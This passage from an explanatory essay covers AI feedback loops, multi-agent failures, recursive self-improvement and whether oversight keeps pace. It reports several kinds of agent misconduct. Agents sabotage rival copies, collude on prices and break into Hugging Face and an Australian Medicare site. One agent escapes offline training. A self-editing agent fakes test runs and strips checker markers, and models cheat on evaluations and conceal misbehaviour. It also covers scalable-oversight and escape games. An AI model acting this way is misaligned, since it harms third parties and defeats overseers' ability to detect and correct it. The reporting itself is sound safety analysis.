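LCO helped all four models, but the simple prompt worked better on two of them. GPT-4's engagement scores kept rising with LCO, though GPT-3.5 assigned those scores in place of real readers. In a test with three candidates per step, LCO needed about 24 model calls per task, compared with fewer than five for an ordinary agent.

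In a second set of tasks, agents used simulated tools in situations where they could leak private data or lose money. LCO reduced GPT-4's rate of unsafe behaviour from 22% to 7% in the main comparison. Elsewhere the paper gives the reduced rate as 0.7% and doesn't explain the difference, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

Wan and colleagues tested whether competition between agents makes the loop worse. They had several agents write tweets and showed all of them the most engaging one after each round. They conclude that competition strongly reinforced the harm, but toxicity rose in 69% of GPT-4's runs under competition and in 76% when it worked alone, so their figures don't show that competition added anything.

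None of these results gives a loop gain, because the experiments measured how often toxicity rose, not how much it rose per round. All four models are also old. The experiments still show that harm can build up over repeated attempts even when the model doesn't change, and that rules written beforehand can often prevent it.

### When a chain becomes a loop

Errors can also grow as they pass from one agent to the next, even if they never return to the agent that made them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents, with the same tools and total computing budget. When agents worked separately and only pooled their results, the system amplified errors in their working by a factor of 17.2. The factor was 4.4 when a central coordinator checked their work.

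These figures don't measure loop gain. The agents that worked separately never saw each other's output, so there was no loop, and the 17.2 reflects a lack of checking. Even in a real loop, a total of 17.2 could come from a single round or from 20 rounds with a gain of about 1.15 each.

A chain becomes a loop when agents write to something they will later read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that came across the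 file then took it as proof that the list was real.

The agents each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox. The false belief didn't grow much, but it hardly faded either, which corresponds to a gain of about 1. A correction was a single message in the chat, whereas the file was there whenever an agent looked. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling shared files with who made them and on what evidence, which would have shown that the agents had made this one themselves.

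### Anthropic's multi-agent experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides the most varied evidence on newer models. It describes what groups of Claude agents did when they had to share a computer, a market or a codebase.

In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Sending more requests is sensible for one agent that can't get through, but it makes the queue worse for all the others, which then send more requests too.

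Similarity among the agents makes this kind of loop more dangerous. Suppose 30 agents share a server, and each responds to a slowdown by sending enough extra requests to cause another slowdown 4% as large. Their combined gain is 30 × 0.04 = 1.2, so the slowdown grows until the server stops responding. If ten of them wait instead, the gain is 0.8 and the slowdown passes. People in a queue usually vary at least that much, but copies of one model often don't. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them independently gave their branch of the code the same name.

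Anthropic also created a conflict on purpose by instructing three copies of the same model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. Every model tested soon assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing it. The agents locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's work. Each countermeasure gave the others more reason to believe they were under attack.

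The experimenters ran this experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the rest, or didn't end at all. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often after an agent had worked out that the others simply had different instructions. Sometimes the truce came only after one agent had won by force and then reversed what it had done. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. This is a much better outcome than sabotage, but the agents didn't consult their users.

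The results suggest that better models can make a conflict escalate less by explaining themselves, but Anthropic warns that greater capability doesn't guarantee this. Its more capable models were also quicker to take forceful action. The set-up was artificial, since somebody had to give three agents incompatible orders, but Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use.

A stable feedback loop can still do harm. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they could communicate privately, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they couldn't communicate, they matched each other's prices, which were posted on a public board, to the penny. If rivals match every price cut, nobody gains much by cutting, so the loop damps any move towards lower prices and customers keep paying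 too much.

### What raises or lowers the gain

Groups of agents could correct errors if their members noticed different things and told each other. Anthropic tested this by giving four agents shared facts that pointed to the wrong choice and private facts that together pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of the other models 17 to 36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Using different models in a group has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In the AI Village, the imaginary contact list spread even though the agents came from several companies.

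However, agents can behave alike without feedback between them. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find their message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some of those that joined the attack on Hugging Face may therefore have been following the others less than it seemed, and mostly reacting in the same way to the same impossible task. Cutting the agents' communications would stop them from influencing each other, but it wouldn't prevent a reaction they all share. Anderson also cites a 2026 study which found that the spread of bad ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

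Delay can turn a correction into a new source of error. Suppose an agent restocks a warehouse and each day orders 1.2 times the current shortage, or removes 1.2 times the surplus. With up-to-date figures, a shortage of 10 units becomes a surplus of 2, then a shortage of 0.4, and soon disappears. If the agent applies the same rule to the previous day's figures, the shortage stays at 10 for a day, then becomes a surplus of 2, then 14, then about 12, followed by a shortage of 5, then 19, and the swings keep growing. Either fresher figures or smaller corrections would fix this.

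Slow loops give people more time to act, but they can be harder to recognise. In the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, one cycle of the loop might take years, and no chart would show a five-minute plunge.

The best-tested remedy for fast loops is still the automatic pause. After the flash crash, American exchanges began to halt trading in any covered share that moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The halts were triggered for about a dozen shares in the first few months, and Berman considered the trial a success. But the halts haven't solved the problem entirely. On 24 August 2015, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, again diverged from the value of their holdings.

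Pauses will be harder to arrange for AI agents than for E-Mini trades, which all went through one exchange, so one switch could stop them all. A company that runs all its own agents can build a similar switch and save copies of their work to restore if something goes wrong. But when agents from different companies deal with each other over the open internet, no single organisation can stop them all. If only the careful companies pause, they may remove the agents that were limiting the error.

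## Does AI progress speed itself up?

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, which helps them build better models, which then do more of the work. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case of this feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Such an explosion would make runaway optimisation more dangerous, because people would have less time to find and correct a flawed goal before a more capable system arrived.

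Hardly anyone denies that the loop exists. The dispute is over whether it's strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

### Self-improving agents and self-improving companies

The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, which suggests a single agent that rewrites itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2025, comes close to this. It is a coding agent that edits its own program, meaning the tools, prompts and procedures around a language model. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps the working versions in an archive, from which it picks some to edit further. Its scores rose considerably over many rounds, although the language model never changed.

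The agent also gamed its own measure of improvement. It sometimes claimed to have run tests when it hadn't, so the researchers had it try to fix this and scored each version with an automatic checker. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checker relied on, against its instructions. This is ordinary reward hacking, but a self-modifying agent can pass the trick on to every version descended from it.

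AI companies improve their models less directly than an agent that edits itself. People decide what to try, agents do a growing share of the work, and the result is usually a new model rather than an edited copy of the agent that helped build it. This gives people a chance to step in between rounds. Companies also judge a new model by much more than one score, though they still rely heavily on tests that a model might game. Nearly all the evidence on acceleration concerns companies.

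### Fast growth and accelerating growth

In an intelligence explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last. Something that doubles every year grows fast, but it doesn't accelerate in this sense, because its doubling time stays the same.

Most analyses use an equation that economists developed for innovation in general. Let S be the level of software, roughly how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. Research raises it at the rate

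dS/dt = c · S^(1 − β) · E^λ

where E is research effort and c is a constant. λ is the return to effort: doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ. β reflects how fast ideas get harder to find: with the same researchers, every doubling of S divides the growth rate by 2^β.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, so E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

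S^(λ − β)

and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. The table gives the length of each doubling in months if the first one takes a year:

| | λ − β = 0.3 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 9.7 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Fifth doubling | 5.2 | 12 | 27.6 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.8 | 12 | 78.0 |
| First ten together | 56 | 120 | 363 |

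At 0.3, each doubling takes about 0.81 times as long as the one before. At −0.3, each takes about 1.23 times as long, so progress continues but keeps slowing down, even though AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily bring about an explosion if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. I. J. Good had thought it "unquestionably" would.

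The doublings in the 0.3 column add up to 12/(1 − 0.81), or about 64 months (using the unrounded ratio). The equation fits infinitely many doublings into those 64 months, so S becomes infinite, which can't happen in reality. The twentieth doubling would take about a week and the fortieth less than three hours, but chips have a maximum speed, and researchers have to solve some problems one after another. There is also a limit to how much software can get out of a given chip, so λ − β must eventually turn negative.

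Practical limits would probably matter much sooner. Chan and colleagues note that long training runs can now take three months or more. The eighth doubling in the 0.3 column would take only 2.8 months. The seven doublings before it would still make software 128 times better, and companies might get round the limit by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by training more efficiently. The equation therefore supports a burst of progress of unknown size, but not unlimited progress.

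### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), argued from past data that the loop could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Its basic method is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If software has improved faster, λ is probably larger than β.

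The answer is sensitive to the figures used. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI training efficiency has tripled each year, and that research inputs, including staff and computing power for experiments, have roughly tripled too. That puts the ratio of λ to β at about 1, on the border. But their listed estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If inputs still roughly triple, a 2.5-fold gain gives a ratio of about 0.8, and a tenfold gain gives about 2.1.

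Chan and colleagues use 2025 estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research, with central values of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages across the areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software improvement, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

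This calculation deserves caution, partly because it starts from the day AI does all the research, which hasn't come yet. With the same figures, S becomes infinite after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speed-up, so the equation is close to breaking down when it produces that result. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fizzle out.

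Chan and colleagues discuss biases in both directions. In the past, companies added computing power and researchers at the same time, so some of the progress credited to software may have come from more chips, which would make the true ratio lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of mediocre ones. If one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, the ratio should be higher.

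### Would computing power run out?

The simple equation ignores experiments, which need chips. Twice as many bakers can't bake twice as much bread if the ovens are already full, and in the same way millions of AI researchers might end up waiting for computing time. (Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's.)

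In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, known as the elasticity of substitution. They looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back progress.

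The estimate was 2.58 in one version of the analysis and −0.10 in the other. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The first version counts raw computing power as the input. Computing power got cheaper, and companies responded by using much more of it per employee. The second version counts experiments on nearly the same scale as the largest models. These got more expensive because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing power fell.

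If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If it is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. The analysis uses 27 observations and assumes, based on a single press report about OpenAI, that every company's research computing was always one third of its training computing. A different constant ratio wouldn't affect the results, but a changing ratio could ruin the second estimate in particular. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, which at least suggests that nobody outside the companies knows the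 ratio well.

Companies may not need experiments on that scale. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments and that more research could improve the method, though small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many. But this is a fixed gain, and to remove the bottleneck AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

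Choosing experiments well also saves computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests better judgement, but doesn't show how much computing power it would save.

### Would people hold it up?

Work that only people can do may also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that let the same chips run more AI research from gains that let AI take over tasks only people could do before. It treats research tasks as complements, so plenty of one kind of work can't fully make up for too little of another. If people must still do a tenth of the work, and that tenth can't overlap with the rest, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process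 only ten times faster. For a larger speedup, AI has to take over some of that tenth.

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about the software itself. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, the total would only halve. They expect such unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to help with the harder part.

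Together, these objections resemble Thorstad's case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe the hypothesis as the claim that human-level AI "will unlock rapid further progress", ending in systems far more capable than any human. Thorstad argues that this extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas all count against it. He adds that ability often rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. For example, computing power grew exponentially for decades, while chess programs' ratings rose by roughly the same number of points each year.

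The chess example is less damaging than it looks. Every extra 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so whether ability grew slowly or exponentially depends on how it is measured. Thorstad's request for evidence is harder to answer. Evidence of short bursts of acceleration wouldn't be enough, because the hypothesis is that growth continues until AI is far more capable than people.

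### How fast AI is improving

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast AI is progressing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best models of early 2025 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and found that this had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A year or so later, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), concludes that the abilities AI needs for AI research are still improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure.

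A steady doubling every three months is extremely fast, but it doesn't show that progress is accelerating. The drop in doubling time from seven months to three is evidence of acceleration, though AI didn't necessarily cause it. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar change in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. At that point AI could complete only tasks that took people less than an hour, so it can't have been doing much of the research. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a heavier reliance on reinforcement learning. New techniques like these can speed up progress once without causing AI progress to speed itself up.

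Chip supply is relevant only to the speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from earlier in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. This growth comes from factories and investment, which are mostly outside the software loop. It still affects how to read the other figures, because as long as companies keep adding chips at this rate, nobody can directly observe what would happen if software had to improve on a fixed supply of chips.

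### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

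METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up, and considers the 80% very uncertain. The earlier rate may have been unusually low, and the index measures tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't examine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration.

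The finding supports the idea that AI is now causing a good part of the acceleration, but it doesn't show that λ is larger than β. When a company gains a large number of AI assistants, its research effort jumps and progress speeds up, but progress may slow again as ideas get harder to find. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the review and wasn't confident.

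Cunningham and colleagues propose a stricter test, self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress must keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. By their rough calculation, this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI arguably gave engineers no help. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the 15% threshold, and the staff had probably overestimated their gain.

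However, 9% is an average, and recent models seem to help more than earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would have averaged 19% per point. The calculation is therefore decent evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but the threshold could still be close. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

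Productivity figures are hard to convert into overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, AI progress becomes only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data. Anthropic once estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this and guessed that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough. By October, when METR found that progress had roughly doubled, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR treats that figure as very weak evidence, since it came from informal polls and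 a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

The doubling still surprised people who follow the subject closely. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What AI still does badly

Other figures from the companies measure how much of the research AI does, which is a condition for self-acceleration but doesn't demonstrate it. Anthropic said publicly that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Chan and colleagues also report a newer and more informative figure. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. At that pace, the assumption that AI does all the research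 would soon be realistic, but the remaining work is presumably harder to automate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents are getting better at research but still fail at much of it. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. Still, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep their coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that AI labour is already worth a good deal of computing power.

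A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours is far below what METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded about half the time at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and that the gap between them has been growing. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks and the models differ. But the equation depends on AI researchers being good at actual research, so the lower figure is more relevant. Because that figure doubled in seven months, it is more a reason to expect acceleration later than to expect none.

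AI does worst on tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they received useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this kind of research taste proves hard to automate, AI might speed up only the parts of its own development where results can be checked quickly, and people would still have to do the rest.

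Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could transform programming and mathematics while the rest of the economy changed much more slowly, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor would be partly right. But even a narrow acceleration could make runaway optimisation dangerous, because hacking is one of the skills whose results a computer can easily check. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without needing to be good at skills that are harder to check, such as philosophy.

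## Can oversight keep pace with capability?

If AI companies build better models more quickly, the people who check those models have more to check and less time to do it. They also get better tools, because AI can read logs and transcripts far faster than a person can. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and argues that automating the research could widen the gap or narrow it. Even a company with good monitoring tools may skip checks that are expensive or slow.

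The claim that capability outruns oversight is too vague to test as it stands. In practice, oversight fails if any one of these is true:

1. Nobody notices the harm until it's done.
2. The people or tools judging the work can't tell good work from bad.
3. Tests no longer predict how a model behaves in real use.
4. The people who notice a problem can't stop it, or choose not to.

### Noticing in time

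Monitoring is fast enough if noticing and stopping a problem takes less time than the damage does. At Hugging Face, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access and six days after Hugging Face locked them out.

Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June. The company had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then turned to a site with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on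 the server without an account or password. It read some of the site's internal program files and settings, and left a small test file. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The damage was small. The site holds only aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who called the impact "relatively minor".

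The delays are more worrying. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and test runs. The Australian government's own systems had not detected it, and OpenAI told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" in the meantime. The agency's staff read the email a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

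The table compares these delays with two others (Australian dates for Medicare, where the break-in happened on 18 June by American time):

| Incident | Start | End of the delay | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11 days |
| Borrowed test tokens | 26 June | OpenAI knows by 25 September | At most 91 days |
| Medicare site, detection | 19 June | OpenAI knows by 12 August | At most 54 days |
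| Medicare site, notification | 19 June | OpenAI emails the agency, 10 September | 83 days |
| Offline agent reaches a public chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI's alert, the same day | 15 minutes |

Better monitoring would shorten the 54 days it took OpenAI to find the Medicare breach, but not the 29 days it then took to tell anyone. That delay matters because the owner of a hacked site can't repair a flaw it doesn't know about. A legal duty to report quickly would do more to shorten it.

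Outsiders have sometimes reported agents' misbehaviour before the developer did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it hadn't disclosed the episode. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* says the company has now notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them.

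The chatbot incident is the best evidence that detection is improving. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got out through a network flaw. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

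OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, classifiers now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. It has also added a monitor for long-running agents that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user reviews it. When OpenAI replayed cases in which a model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but known cases are an easier test than new kinds of misbehaviour would be.

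A response within three hours would probably have cut the Hugging Face attack short. It would have come too late to stop the accounting agent, which did its damage in under an hour, and far too late to stop an agent from deleting a database. Stopping the chatbot run took about ten times as long as noticing the problem, so quicker alerts alone won't save much more time.

### Judging the work

A fast alert is useless if the overseer can't tell whether what it's looking at is harmful. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight falls as the overseen model pulls ahead. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misbehaviour, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

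1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard that is 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To connect them to general ability, Engels and colleagues use models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They assume that a model needs some minimum general ability to play at all, that its skill then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and that it levels off once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. If the line is steeper for Guards than for Houdinis, oversight gets easier as both sides gain the same amount of general ability.

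Language models played four such games. The last column estimates the Guard's chance of success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the one secret killer among them | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
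| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a short program | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate looks like the best of the four, but 51.7% is barely better than no oversight, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. A 400-point gap is large, though. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

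The slopes are more encouraging than the percentages, because in three of the four games Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis were no better at hiding a working flaw, only more likely to produce one.

The estimates already assume that the overseer makes the best use of a chain. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the model people are worried about. Every link has to hold, so the chances multiply. Suppose the first Guard is 800 points behind the final Houdini in general ability, and that both players' skill at the game rises one point for every point of general ability. Engels and colleagues' formulas then give the following chances of success:

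| Links in the chain | Game favours the Guard by 400 points at equal ability | Game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

Splitting the capability gap between overseer and agent into smaller steps improves oversight if checking is easier than cheating to begin with, and otherwise makes it worse. This gives some support to the view that accidents will be containable, because engineers can often arrange the work so that it's easy to check. But even in the favourable case, the best chain of steps fails two times out of three.

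The risk also accumulates if companies have to repeat the exercise for every new generation of models. If each attempt fails with probability p, and any failure means losing control for good, the chance of still being in control after k attempts is (1 − p)^k. With a 10% risk per generation, that chance falls below half after the seventh attempt. Companies could reduce the total risk by making each generation safer or by building fewer generations.

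None of these percentages is a forecast for a real company. The experimenters told the models to misbehave rather than training them to, so a model with its own reasons to hide something might behave differently. Writing a story about an escape is also much easier than escaping, and a person could have spotted many of the hidden flaws. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Chatbot Arena partly measures which answers people like. The work is mainly useful for showing how strongly the result depends on the type of task.

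More recent evidence comes from agents that nobody told to cheat. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, gave 17 models up to 38 research tasks each. The models cheated 2.9% of the time on narrow tasks, where they had to hand over something like a working program, and 30.5% of the time on open-ended tasks, where they could also shape the experiment and the report. On one open-ended task, every model that did it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

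The tenfold difference is a problem for oversight because open-ended research leaves the least evidence for a reviewer to check. In the 51 runs where Huang and colleagues could identify the first sign of cheating, it appeared a median of 71% of the way through, so a reviewer who read only the first half would have missed most cases. An AI evaluator decided which runs counted as cheating, but it had the full record of each run and automatic checks for things like reading the answer file. Companies that want to review this much work will need AI to do most of the reading, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack.

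### What tests can still predict

Companies rely largely on tests to decide which models to release and with which safeguards. The results are hard to interpret when a model cheats. On 26 June, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained.

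METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the longest tasks then have no data. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-run trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR's November update makes the same complaint about AI research abilities in general.

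METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had caught the model concealing misbehaviour and had told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to hide them. Tests can't easily distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour well, and METR thinks doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

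The reassurance has not held up. An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare site about a week before METR published, and OpenAI didn't know. On the day of publication, other agents gained administrator rights over OpenAI's package server.

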